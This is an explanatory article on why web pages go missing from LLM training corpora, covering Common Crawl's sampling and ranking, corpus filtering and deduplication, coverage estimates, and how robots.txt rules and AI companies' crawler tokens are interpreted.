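# What web crawls leave out of AI training data: exclusion rules, unrendered pages, size limits, deduplication and closed platforms

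## From web page to training text

A large language model learns to predict the next token (roughly a short word or part of one) in a text from the tokens before it. The text it learns from is its training corpus, and current corpora run to trillions of tokens. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a mid-sized model, describes a corpus of 20.7 trillion. Much of this text comes from the public web, where a crawler (a program that automatically fetches pages and follows their links to find more) can collect it in bulk.

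A web page becomes training text in two stages, usually run by different people. In the first, a crawler finds an address and checks the site's robots.txt, a file that specifies which addresses named crawlers may fetch. It then requests the page and stores whatever the server sends back. In the second, someone building a corpus extracts the readable text from the stored response, filters out what looks like junk, and deduplicates the rest by removing documents or passages that repeat others. A text can be lost at any of these steps, and it is impossible to tell from the finished corpus which one removed it.

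### Common Crawl

Common Crawl, a small American non-profit that publishes a free archive of crawled pages, does the first half for much of the field. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, the year he left Google, and was its only funder for most of its history. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for Mozilla that draws on interviews with the organisation's staff, describes Common Crawl's aim as giving researchers and small companies web data that only a big search company could otherwise collect. The organisation had three employees when Baack did the research.

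Common Crawl's crawler is called CCBot, and its archive comes out in snapshots, each covering about two weeks of fetching. The latest at the time of writing, described in *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), contains 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains. They were fetched between 6 and 19 November and take up 382 tebibytes (TiB) uncompressed. October's snapshot had 2.16 billion pages. Snapshots were somewhat larger a year earlier, with 2.61 billion pages in October 2025. The front page of Common Crawl's website, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, gives a rate of three to five billion new pages a month, but no snapshot since at least August 2025 has reached that.

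The same front page puts the whole archive at over 300 billion pages. These are captures, so a page that CCBot visited in ten different months counts ten times. About 35% of the addresses in the November snapshot were new to the archive. The archive is a sample, and the organisation's main crawl engineer told Baack that it is "very, very small" compared with the number of addresses that exist.

Common Crawl has still been a major source of training data for language models. Baack examined 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30, or 64%, had trained on a filtered version of it. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens in the dataset for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. More recently, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* reports processing Common Crawl data up to October 2025.

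AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). Search Engine Journal points out that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, fetches pages only for OpenAI, whereas pages fetched by CCBot are available to anyone who trains on the open web. Much less is public about the private crawls. Penedo and colleagues write that developers often treat their curation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets", and Baack notes that OpenAI disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training data. Outsiders can search Common Crawl for a missing page, but they cannot search OpenAI's collection. Findings about Common Crawl apply only partly to OpenAI's collection, because a login page stops both crawlers but a robots.txt file can block CCBot and allow GPTBot.

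### What the archive stores

Common Crawl publishes each snapshot in three file types. Common Crawl's *Get Started* shows a sample record of each, using Wikipedia's article on Saturn.

WARC files hold CCBot's request, the server's reply with its technical headers, and the HTML as it arrived. The HTML for the Saturn page was 634,511 bytes. WAT files hold metadata computed from the WARC files, such as the headers, the page's title and its list of links. WET files hold only the plain text. The Saturn sample, which comes from an earlier visit, is 80,489 bytes long and opens with "Jump to content", "Main menu" and other navigation labels before any text about the planet. When compressed, the November snapshot's WARC files take up 87.78 TiB, its WAT files 14.26 TiB and its WET files 6.03 TiB. Two smaller sets hold the robots.txt files that CCBot collected and the server replies that reported something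 other than success.

The navigation labels in WET text are a problem for training language models. Penedo and colleagues trained small models, identical except for their data, on 28 billion tokens each of either WET text or text that they had extracted from the WARC files with trafilatura, an open-source tool. The models trained on the WARC text did clearly better. Most large pipelines now parse the HTML themselves, according to *FLUX* (2026). The choice of extraction tool therefore determines which words on a page count as its text before any filter runs.

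### From archive to corpus

Common Crawl deliberately does little cleaning. Its director told Baack that a researcher might need the pages the organisation removed (for example, to measure hate speech). Corpus builders therefore clean the data themselves. Baack sorts their methods into language detection, simple rules about keywords and form, classifiers that compare a page with text the builder considers good, and deduplication.

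Few builders publish how much each step removes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, do. They work at the Chinese company Meituan and built an English corpus from the snapshots of 2013 to 2024:

| Step | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Raw documents | 184.9 |
| After removing exact duplicates | 41.4 |
| After blocking spam and adult sites | 39.1 |
| After rules about form | 34.2 |
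| After a model scored the writing | 23.2 |

The biggest cut loses the least content, since deleting an exact copy leaves another copy in place. The later cuts remove text outright, and how much they remove depends heavily on settings. With the traditional thresholds for the rules about form, Li and colleagues would have kept 12.7 billion documents at that step instead of 34.2 billion. They found that those thresholds threw out good mathematical and technical pages because such pages contain so many symbols.

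Four corpora built on Common Crawl come up again and again in research on training data. All of them predate 2025.

- C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a Google dataset made from a single snapshot of April 2019 with simple rules, such as keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark.
- RefinedWeb, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, used Common Crawl alone and relied on more extensive rules and deduplication, without AI classifiers.
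- Dolma, which Soldaini and colleagues presented in 2024 as an open corpus of three trillion tokens, mixes Common Crawl with other sources; the fully open OLMo models now use a successor, Dolma 3, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) records.
- FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, held 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots when Penedo and colleagues described it in 2024, and *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) now puts it at 18.5 trillion.

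### One forum thread and seven ways to lose it

Suppose a small forum for people who repair old knitting machines has a thread about a carriage that keeps jamming. After forty replies, somebody posts a fix that no other web page explains, along with a few lines of code for the machine's controller.

CCBot first has to find the thread's address, which it does by following links and reading sitemaps (files in which a site lists its pages). If the only link to the thread is in a Facebook post, CCBot will never find it, because Facebook blocks the crawler. CCBot may also take a long time to visit an address it has found. Common Crawl's database held about 25 billion addresses in August 2023, several times as many as one snapshot can hold, and the organisation favours domains that many other domains link to.

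The crawler next checks the site's robots.txt file. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a line naming CCBot and a line disallowing the whole site are enough to keep the crawler away. If the file contains both lines, the crawler is not allowed to fetch the thread.

A server may refuse a crawler that robots.txt permits, returning an error code or a page asking the visitor to prove that they are human. The refusal often comes from the company that carries the site's traffic, and the forum's owner may not know about it. Burns (2026) warns in Common Crawl's guide for site owners, *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, that the default settings of such companies now "silently block" crawlers. Fernandez (2026) reports in *Common Crawl published an AI visibility audit* that Cloudflare, one of the largest of these companies, has blocked AI crawlers by default on new domains since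 July 2025.

A request can also succeed without the posts being in the response. Some forum software sends a nearly empty page with a script that loads the posts once the page is open. A browser runs the script to produce the text a visitor sees, which is called rendering. CCBot makes a static fetch, meaning it downloads the HTML without running any scripts. The archive then holds the forum's title and menu but none of the forty replies.

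Long pages can lose their ends because Common Crawl limits how much of each file it stores. The limit has been 5 MiB since March 2025 and was 1 MiB before that. The Saturn article, at about 0.6 MiB, fits within both limits, and so would most threads. A thread whose software embeds every photograph in the HTML might not, and it would then lose its last replies, including the fix.

Even if the whole thread reaches the archive, a corpus builder can still discard it. C4's rules drop any page that contains a curly bracket, to exclude computer code, so the few lines of code for the controller would cause the entire discussion to be dropped. C4 also removes lines that don't end in terminal punctuation, which are common in forum posts. When Penedo and colleagues applied this rule by itself to the same 2019 snapshot, it removed around 30% of all tokens. Another builder working from the same snapshot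 might keep the thread.

Finally, the thread may never have been public. The forum's members may have moved to an invitation-only chat server, or the owner may have put the discussions behind a login. Common Crawl has no pages that require a login, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that it therefore lacks a lot of social media.

### Why the cause matters

In all seven cases the model is trained without the thread, but the cases have little in common for anyone deciding whether or how to address the gap.

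| How the thread was lost | Whose decision it was | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Never discovered | Nobody's, or the crawler operator's if the address was known | A link from a well-connected site, or a sitemap |
| Forbidden | Usually the site owner's | The owner's permission |
| Refused | The owner's or the network provider's | A change of settings, if the owner wants one |
| Not rendered | Nobody's; a side effect of the site's design | Posts in the HTML itself, or a crawler that runs scripts |
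| Cut off | The crawler operator's | A higher size limit |
| Discarded | The corpus builder's | Different filters on the same archive |
| Never public | The platform's or its members' | A licence, or the members' consent |

Only some of these omissions reflect a site owner's wishes. A robots.txt rule against CCBot is the clearest case, and a crawler that evaded it would be overriding the owner. A crawler that learned to run scripts would, on most sites, only be reading what the owner had meant everyone to read. Refusals are harder to interpret, since the same error code can come from an owner who objects to AI training or from one who has never opened the settings page. Some objections don't appear in any file. *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* (Southern, 2026) reports that the publishers' group Digital Content Next sent Common Crawl a cease and desist letter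 in June 2026. Forum owners also did not write the threads on their sites. The person who posted the fix for the knitting machine might have wanted it spread as widely as possible, or might have hated the idea, and robots.txt has no way to record either view.

The order of the steps also matters. Paris (2026) points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched. A discarded thread is easy to restore because its HTML is still in the archive, but a thread that CCBot never fetched needs a new visit, and the forum may have closed by then. An early loss can also hide a later one. If the owner lifts a ban on CCBot but the forum needs scripts to display its text, the archive gains an empty page. Lifting a restriction may therefore add less text than the number of pages it covered suggests.

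A page missing from Common Crawl's archive can still end up in a model's training data, because a company's own crawler may have fetched it or another site may have copied it. Penedo and colleagues note that the web contains many aggregators and mirrors. Burns therefore overstates the case for letting CCBot in when he writes, "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." A page in the archive may also never reach a model, since every corpus builder filters the archive again. The archive contains evidence of most of the losses that happen during crawling. Its copies of robots.txt show which sites forbade CCBot, its stored error replies show which sites refused it, and anyone can open the pages that were saved empty, but it has no record of addresses CCBot never learned of.

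## Which pages a crawler chooses to visit

The knitting-machine thread could be missing from a snapshot even if its forum allowed CCBot and sent complete pages. Common Crawl knows of far more addresses than it can fetch in two weeks, so every snapshot is a sample, and many pages are absent only because the crawler fetched others instead. According to its statistics page, Common Crawl aims for a diverse sample that varies from month to month, with frequent captures of popular pages.

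### How Common Crawl ranks domains

The crawler draws its sample from a database called the CrawlDB. According to Baack, the database stores a score for each address, the time of the last fetch and whether that fetch succeeded. New addresses come from earlier crawls, sitemaps and smaller crawls that Common Crawl runs just to find links. Between 2013 and 2016, the organisation relied mainly on lists of addresses from donors, including the search engine startup blekko. When the donations dwindled, it needed its own way to tell worthwhile addresses from spam.

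It settled on harmonic centrality, which measures how easily one can reach a site by following links from other sites. For a site x, the formula is

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

where the sum runs over every other site y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. If no chain of links leads from y to x, then y adds nothing.

In an example with four sites, a blog and a yarn shop link to a craft magazine, and the knitting forum links to the shop. The magazine gets 1 each for the blog and the shop and ½ for the forum, which is two links away, for a score of 2.5. The shop scores 1, and the blog and the forum score 0 because no site links to them. If the blog also linked to the forum, the forum's score would rise to 1. If the magazine linked to the forum instead, the forum would score 2, with 1 for the magazine and ½ each for the blog and the shop, which could reach it through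 the magazine.

On the real web the jump is much larger. *cc host dataset*, a table of hosts that CCBot captured in May 2026, includes some with scores of 0, 1 or 4 and others with scores between 9 million and 13 million. One link from a site that millions of others can reach is enough to move a host from the first group to the second. CCBot can still visit a host with a score of 0, and it fetched the login and registration pages of one.

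Common Crawl chose this measure because it considered it more resistant to spam than alternatives such as Google's PageRank, in which a link counts for more if it comes from an important page. But the measure makes the crawl less likely to include communities with few links from outside. A high score also doesn't mean that a site has much text. The link graph counts links to images, scripts and web fonts, as Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* explains, so a server that supplies fonts to many sites can rank well without holding any prose.

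To choose pages for a snapshot, the crawler gives each page its domain's score and adjusts it for the time since the last fetch, favouring pages it has never fetched or hasn't fetched for a while. Common Crawl then moves the score threshold up or down until the selection fits a fixed total. The domain's score also limits how many of its pages can be included, so every snapshot contains only part of Wikipedia, and a small forum might get its front page and a handful of threads. Common Crawl keeps the total fixed partly because of money, but its director also told Baack that a crawl ten times the size would reach further into low-ranked pages and bring back more junk.

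Some links don't help a crawler find a page. Sites can mark a link "nofollow" to ask crawlers not to follow it, and many forums and blogs mark every link their users post this way to discourage spam. A crawler that respects the mark won't discover pages through those links. Crawlers also miss links that a script adds after the page loads if they download the page without running its scripts.

### Pages missing from one snapshot

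CCBot estimates how often each page changes and gradually reduces its visits to pages that seldom change. This frees visits for new pages, but Common Crawl (2026) acknowledges that it also makes the archive's completeness hard to judge. The crawler stops revisiting pages such as a forum thread whose last reply came in 2019, so the thread may be missing from twenty snapshots in a row even though it appears in the one before them. On Common Crawl's own website, the pages that the crawler has already fetched and treats as fresh enough to skip far outnumber those it fetches in any one crawl.

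Anyone looking for a missing page therefore has to search the indexes of all the snapshots. A training corpus also misses pages that appear only in snapshots it doesn't use. C4 uses a single monthly snapshot, so it lacks any page that CCBot skipped that month. FineWeb draws on 96 snapshots, which gave CCBot many more chances to capture each page.

Revisits still take up most of a crawl. In 2023 the main crawl engineer said that about half of the addresses had been fetched before. Vaughan and Nagel's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 783 million new addresses among 2.16 billion pages, which leaves about 64% for revisits. The share was about 77% in June 2026, based on the figures in Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The crawler can also be slow to notice changes. When Common Crawl moved many of its own pages in 2023, CCBot took a couple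 of months to work through the redirects, according to Common Crawl's *Introducing the Host Index* (2025).

### Estimating coverage

If the web never changed, repeated sampling would eventually find nearly all of it. Suppose there is a fixed set of pages and each crawl picks a share c of them at random. A page escapes one crawl with probability 1 − c and escapes T crawls with probability (1 − c)^T, so T crawls together find a share of

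1 − (1 − c)^T

With c = 0.1, twelve crawls find 72% of the pages, and thirty-six find 98%. With c = 0.02, twelve crawls find 22%, and thirty-six find 52%.

The real archive departs from this because the ranking makes some pages far more likely to be crawled than others, and because pages appear and vanish. Paris, working with Hande Çelikkanat and Luca Foppiano at Common Crawl, accounts for this turnover by adding a survival rate, α. In each round, the crawler samples a share c of the page population, called the coverage rate. A share α of the population then survives, and new, uncrawled pages replace the rest. The model makes two predictions that can be checked against published counts.

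A page from one crawl reappears k crawls later only if it survives k rounds and the crawler then picks it. If α is the probability that a page survives each round and c is the probability that the crawler picks a surviving page, the expected overlap is c × α^k. With α = 0.95 and c = 0.5, consecutive crawls share 47.5% of their pages, and crawls twelve rounds apart share 27%.

The other is the discovery curve, the number of distinct pages found after T crawls. Let r = α(1 − c), the chance that a page survives a round while the crawler misses it. As a multiple of the size of one crawl, the curve is

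T(1 − α)/(1 − r) + αc(1 − r^T)/(1 − r)²

With α = 1 this reduces to the formula for an unchanging web. With α = 0.95 and c = 0.5, twelve crawls find 2.9 times as many distinct pages as one crawl. On an unchanging web, that ratio would level off at 2, because each crawl covers half the pages. With α = 0.95 it keeps growing, because in the long run about 9.5% of the pages in each crawl are new.

Under these assumptions, repeated crawling still misses some pages because they disappear before the crawler first picks them. The chance that the crawler misses a new page and the page then disappears is (1 − c)(1 − α) in the page's first round, and it is multiplied by r in each later round. The sum over all rounds is (1 − c)(1 − α)/(1 − r), or 4.8% in the example.

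Paris tested the model on the domains in 51 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2025, and it did not fit. The overlaps implied a higher survival rate than the discovery curve did, because recurring domains dominate the overlaps while newcomers dominate the discovery curve. A single pair of rates can't describe both, so Paris split the population into a persistent core, which never dies and which the crawler always samples, and a changing remainder with its own rates. Both kinds of data then gave a core of about 40% of domains. That figure is approximate because the paper sets the minimum overlap equal to the core's share of the population, but by its own definitions the minimum should be the core's share of a snapshot, which is somewhat larger. The two fits still give different estimates of coverage outside the core, probably because the remainder is itself a mixture.

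The paper's coverage rate for Common Crawl, about 0.78, is the share of domains eligible under the crawler's policy from which CCBot has captured at least one page. The link graph that Common Crawl built from its April to June 2026 crawls contains 121.1 million domains, and the June snapshot has pages from 33.6 million of them, or 28%. Some of the others are presumably dead or have nothing to read. The knitting forum could belong to the core for years without CCBot fetching the thread with the fix.

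Paris's only estimates for individual pages come from another archive, the German Academic Web. A different crawler collected it twice a year from about 150 German academic homepages. In that archive, the core was only about 6%, the survival rate was 0.62 and the coverage rate was 0.51. If those rates hold outside the core, about 27% of the pages there vanish before any crawl captures them. Common Crawl visits more often and covers different sites, so the share of pages it loses this way could be quite different.

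### Why the number of hosts fell

The survival rate in this model reflects only what the crawler can capture, so it cannot distinguish a site that has started blocking CCBot from one that has closed. This makes a recent fall in the number of hosts harder to explain. A host is a full server name such as forum.example.org, and its registered domain is example.org. *July 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan, 2025) reported captures from 47.6 million hosts, and *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reported 40.2 million.

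| Snapshot | Hosts (millions) | Registered domains (millions) | Pages (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 47.6 | 39.0 | 2.42 |
| October 2025 | 47.0 | 38.5 | 2.61 |
| December 2025 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 2.16 |
| February 2026 | 45.5 | 37.1 | 2.10 |
| March 2026 | 44.0 | 36.1 | 1.97 |
| June 2026 | 40.8 | 33.6 | 2.10 |
| August 2026 | 40.2 | 33.1 | 2.14 |

Most of the fall in the number of domains came after the snapshot that Common Crawl's *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes. The number has since risen slightly, to 34.2 million in the November 2026 snapshot, according to Common Crawl's announcement.

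Smaller crawls can't explain the whole fall in hosts. The snapshot described in Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) had 8% more pages than July's but slightly fewer hosts. From March to August 2026, pages rose by 9% while hosts fell by 9%. Registered domains fell by 15% over the whole period, about as much as hosts did, so Common Crawl didn't simply drop surplus subdomains of a few big hosting services.

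A change in crawl settings is harder to rule out. A higher threshold or a different revisiting rule would change the count even if the web stayed the same. The announcements mention no such change, though they do report other technical changes. *March 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Foppiano, Vaughan and Çelikkanat, 2026) reports a software upgrade that raised the share of fetches over IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, from 0.5% to around 31%. *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) lists new record identifiers and a new compression format. But Common Crawl may not announce every adjustment.

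A crawl can evidently reach many hosts even when the link graph, which feeds the ranking, is sparse. *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025) reports only 3.4 billion links between hosts in the graph for May to July 2025, yet that July's snapshot reached more hosts than any other in the table. The loss of links may therefore not explain the later fall in the number of hosts, which happened as the graph shrank from 12.4 billion links in the winter of 2025–26 to 3.1 billion in the summer of 2026.

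Some of the turnover must come from sites that closed. New sites normally replace them, so closures would lower the total only if fewer new sites were appearing or fewer of them were getting the links they need to rank. The published totals show only the net change.

More server refusals would also produce a fall like this one. The files in which Common Crawl stores errors, redirects and other unsuccessful replies grew from 2.26 TiB in December 2025 to 2.63 TiB in August 2026. More blocking could explain this growth, but more redirects and deleted pages could explain it equally well, and the figures measure bytes rather than sites. A new robots.txt ban would also remove a host, but it would not add any refused page requests to those files.

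Common Crawl's Host Index could separate many of these cases. It has a row for each known host in each crawl, with counts of replies by type and details of the robots.txt fetch. A researcher could look up the hosts that were present in July 2025 but absent in August 2026. A robots.txt that bans CCBot indicates an exclusion rule, and a server that refuses even the request for robots.txt probably has a bot defence. If CCBot made no request, the crawler's own selection is the likely cause. A server that never answered could be dead, or it could have a defence that silently drops the crawler's connection. Telling these apart would require trying the same addresses from an ordinary browser.

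## How robots.txt rules are written and read

A robots.txt ban is the easiest to look up of the reasons a host may be missing from Common Crawl. The file still has to be read carefully, because it can ban CCBot without naming it, and a rule written for CCBot can exempt it from restrictions the owner meant for all crawlers.

Martijn Koster proposed the robots.txt format on a mailing list in February 1994, when a badly behaved crawler could overload a web server. Search engines adopted it within months, but the original rules left many cases undefined, and crawlers handled them differently. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) announced a fuller version that kept the 1994 rules and defined the missing cases. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it in 2022 as *RFC 9309*. *RFC 9309*, by Koster,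 Illyes and colleagues, defines how owners write the file and how crawlers should read it.

### Choosing a group, then a rule

A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group starts with one or more User-agent lines, which give the user-agent tokens of the crawlers it covers. Allow and Disallow lines follow, each with a path, meaning the part of an address after the host's name. To decide whether it may fetch a page, a crawler takes these steps:

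1. It looks for groups that name its own token, ignoring the difference between capitals and small letters. If it finds several, it merges them.
2. If no group names it, it uses the wildcard group, whose User-agent line has an asterisk. If there is no wildcard group either, it may fetch everything.
3. Within its group, it compares each path with the page's address, starting at the first character. Capitals matter here. The longest path that matches decides, and if an Allow and a Disallow tie, the Allow wins.
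4. If no path matches, it may fetch the page.

The knitting-machine forum might have this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
Disallow: /search

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /threads/
Allow: /threads/repair/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

CCBot and GPTBot each have a group. ClaudeBot, which collects training data for Anthropic, has none and falls back on the wildcard group. For four addresses on the forum, the crawlers get these answers:

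| Address | CCBot | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| /threads/repair/jammed-carriage | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| /threads/sales/spare-needles | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| /members/anna | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| /search-tips | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Two of CCBot's rules match the thread about the jammed carriage. The Allow path has 16 characters and the Disallow path has 9. The longer path applies, whatever order the rules are in, so CCBot may fetch the thread. GPTBot's Disallow path is a single slash, which matches every address on the host, but the standard always lets a crawler fetch robots.txt.

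The owner accidentally blocked ClaudeBot from the page of search tips. The owner wanted to keep crawlers out of the forum's search results, but "/search" matches every path that begins with those characters. Writing "/search?" would have blocked the results pages, whose addresses continue with a question mark and the query, but not the tips page.

Paths can also contain an asterisk, which stands for any run of characters, and a dollar sign, which marks the end of an address. Google counts the characters of a path as the owner wrote it, so "Disallow: /*.htm" (six characters) overrides "Allow: /page" (five) for the address /page.htm. If the first path were "/*.ht", the two would tie and the crawler could fetch the page.

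### Rules that reach the wrong crawlers

The table shows that CCBot may fetch /members/anna, even though the first group, the wildcard group, disallows the members' pages. The wildcard group applies only to crawlers that have no group of their own, and CCBot has one. Site owners often mistakenly assume that the wildcard rules apply to every crawler and that the other groups add to them. To keep CCBot out of the members' pages, the owner has to repeat the Disallow line in CCBot's group.

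TechWyse's *Googlebot’s Robots.txt Rules Can Fail When One Line Takes Priority* describes a case on the shop platform Shopify in which the general rules no longer applied to Google's crawler because Googlebot had a separate group. The affected pages were internal search results generated by spam queries. An example in Apple's documentation doesn't fit the standard. The example file has a group for Applebot and forbids the directory /not-allowed/ only in the wildcard group, yet Apple states that Applebot will stay out of that directory. Either the example is wrong or Applebot obeys more rules than the standard requires.

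Crawl-delay makes the mistake especially easy. This line asks a crawler to wait a given number of seconds between requests. It isn't part of the standard, but CCBot obeys it. For owners who want no more than one request every two seconds, Common Crawl suggests a two-line group that names CCBot and sets a delay of 2. That still allows 43,200 pages a day, far more than a small forum has. A delay of an hour, if CCBot honoured one that long, would limit a two-week crawl to 336 pages. Without a Crawl-delay line, CCBot waits a few seconds between requests, and it slows down if the server returns errors or reports too many requests.

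But those two lines also give CCBot its own group, and a group without any Allow or Disallow line permits all addresses. If the wildcard group forbids the whole site and the owner adds the two lines at the end of the file to slow CCBot down, the standard then allows CCBot to fetch everything.

If another group follows, the result can be the opposite. Under the standard, other kinds of lines, such as Crawl-delay, don't end a group, and Google's parser skips them. If a file names CCBot, sets a delay, then names GPTBot and forbids the whole site, a parser that works this way treats the two names as one group and applies the ban to both crawlers. A parser that counts Crawl-delay as a rule would keep the groups separate. Adding "Allow: /" under the delay removes the ambiguity.

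### When the file is missing, broken, long or old

A crawler looks for robots.txt only at the top level of a host. Google's *robots.txt report* notes that subdomains don't inherit the file, so rules at www.example.org have no effect on forum.example.org. A forum that occupies one directory of a larger site can't have its own file, so its owner has to ask whoever runs the larger site to add rules for it.

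If a server answers a request for robots.txt with an error code from 400 to 499, the standard allows the crawler to fetch anything on the host. These codes include 404, for a missing page, and 403, for a refused request. If a bot defence answers CCBot's request for robots.txt with a 403, CCBot may therefore fetch the whole site under the standard, though the defence will probably refuse its later requests too. Anthropic warns site owners that blocking its crawlers' IP addresses may not be a lasting opt-out, because the crawlers then can't read robots.txt.

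Codes from 500 to 599 mean the server failed, and the standard then requires the crawler to treat the whole site as forbidden. If the failure lasts a long time (Koster and colleagues give 30 days as an example), the crawler may either treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy. A site with a neglected server can therefore go from fully closed to fully open without any change to its rules.

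Companies depart from this procedure in different ways. In 2024, Google said it stopped crawling for 12 hours and then used the last good copy of the file for 30 days. Amazon's page, dated October 2026, says its crawlers treat a file they can't fetch as if it didn't exist. Amazon's crawlers could therefore enter the knitting forum during an outage, when a crawler that follows the standard would stay out.

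Some servers return their front page with a success code for any unknown address, including a missing robots.txt. Google looks for valid rules in that page and ignores everything else, so if it finds none, it treats the site as having no restrictions.

The length of a robots.txt file is rarely a problem. Crawlers must read at least the first 500 kibibytes, and Google ignores anything after that. A group that bans one crawler takes about 30 bytes, so more than 16,000 of them would fit. A site that lists forbidden pages one by one could exceed the limit.

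Crawlers may also work from a stored copy of robots.txt. The standard advises against using one for more than 24 hours unless the file is unreachable, and Meta asks owners to allow that long for a change to take effect. Amazon gives the same estimate but lets its crawlers use a copy up to 30 days old. A crawler can therefore miss a ban added shortly before its visit, and the ban doesn't apply to pages it has already collected. Anthropic treats a ban on ClaudeBot as a request to leave the site's future material out of its training data.

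### Tags, terms and passwords

An owner can also put a noindex tag in the page itself to ask search engines to leave the page out of their results. A crawler has to fetch the page to see the tag, so it won't see the tag if robots.txt bars it from the page. Google may then list the bare address in its results because it found links to the page elsewhere.

Companies interpret such tags differently. Search engines introduced noarchive to let owners refuse stored copies of their pages, and Amazon now takes it to mean that the owner refuses model training. Meta asks owners to use robots.txt instead of "non-standard formats like NoAI tags". An owner who relies on a tag has to check each company's documentation. The crawler also finds the tag only after downloading the text.

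Terms of service are written for people, and crawlers don't parse them. They can prohibit uses that robots.txt can't express, but a site owner may have to go to court to enforce them. The lack of a ban in robots.txt is not a licence. In a 2013 case between the Associated Press and the news-monitoring company Meltwater, a US court held that the agency's failure to use robots.txt had not given Meltwater permission to copy its articles.

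A page disallowed by robots.txt is still available to anyone who requests it, whereas access control, such as a password, makes the server withhold the page. Koster and colleagues state that robots.txt rules "are not a form of access authorization" and recommend a login for pages that need protection. They also warn that robots.txt publishes the paths it lists, so anyone who reads the knitting forum's file can see that the site has a directory called /members/.

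### Crawlers for training, search and users' requests

AI companies now run several programs under separate tokens. A training crawler collects pages that may become training text. A search crawler builds the index in which a chatbot or search engine looks for pages. A user-triggered fetcher loads a page because someone has asked a chatbot a question or given it a task. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta use these tokens:

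| Company | Training | Search | Users' requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Amazon | Amazonbot | Amzn-SearchBot | Amzn-User |
| Meta | meta-externalagent | meta-webindexer | meta-externalfetcher |

A site owner can ban GPTBot and allow OAI-SearchBot. This asks OpenAI not to train on the site but keeps the site eligible for ChatGPT's search answers. CCBot doesn't fit any of the columns, because banning it withholds the site from both linguists and AI companies.

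The companies' descriptions of their crawlers don't clearly separate training from other uses. Meta also uses its training crawler for indexing. Amazon uses Amazonbot to improve its products and services, and the pages it collects "may be used" for training. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may visit once and use the pages for both training and search, so a server's log won't always show that a page went into training data.

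Companies treat user-triggered fetchers more like browsers, reasoning that a person asked for the page. Anthropic lets owners exclude Claude-User through robots.txt, but Amazon and Meta warn that their fetchers may not follow the rules, and Google says its own generally ignore them. Until December 2025, OpenAI's documentation applied robots.txt to ChatGPT-User, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. It now warns that the rules "may not apply". Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, advises owners who want to stop such fetchers to have the server refuse them.

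These fetchers probably matter much less for training data than the training crawlers do. Amazon rules out using Amzn-User to collect text for training generative models. Meta is less clear, since it lists "evaluating and improving agentic AI capabilities" among the functions its fetcher supports.

Rules for one company's search crawler can also affect other companies' search engines and crawlers. Fox reports that a ban on Googlebot also keeps a site out of Brave, the search engine that Claude uses. Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot if a file names Googlebot but not Applebot. If a file allows other search crawlers but doesn't mention Amzn-SearchBot, Amzn-SearchBot follows the rules for those crawlers. Both depart from the standard, which requires a crawler that a file doesn't name to go straight to the wildcard group.

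A wildcard ban on the whole site is the broadest rule an owner can write, but some of Google's crawlers ignore it. Google gives the example of AdsBot, which ignores the wildcard group with the permission of the publishers whose ads it checks. Google-Safety ignores the whole file because it looks for malware, according to Google's list of special crawlers.

### What a rule cannot express

A robots.txt rule names a crawler and a path but can't specify a purpose, so a forum owner can't tell CCBot that researchers may study the threads but companies may not train on them. Separate crawler names, or tokens, help only when a company sends a separate crawler for each use. Google may use pages from one crawl for several purposes, so it offers Google-Extended, a token that refers to certain uses of a page rather than to a crawler.

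A robots.txt rule cannot cover part of a page. Suppose a forum member asks the site owner to keep one post, in a thread of forty replies, out of training data. The post's address is /threads/repair/812#post-17, and the owner adds a Disallow line with that path. In robots.txt, the # sign starts a comment, so crawlers read only /threads/repair/812. The line therefore blocks all forty replies, and because paths match from the beginning, it also blocks threads 8120 to 8129. Adding a dollar sign after 812 would unblock those other threads, but the rule would still block every reply in thread 812.

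The owner's rules also apply only to the forum's own host. If another member copies the fix to a blog, the blog's robots.txt applies there instead. If someone mirrored the entire forum on a host whose robots.txt allowed CCBot, or that had no robots.txt, CCBot could fetch every thread the owner had disallowed.

Finally, an owner can't name a crawler they have never heard of, so even a careful list can be incomplete. According to its *Changelog*, Google added a dozen crawlers and fetchers to its documentation on 23 November 2026, including GoogleDocs and pageburst, and explained that they were not new. Google also changes the names of existing ones. In July, it renamed the fetcher for its NotebookLM research tool, though it promised to keep supporting the old name for the time being.

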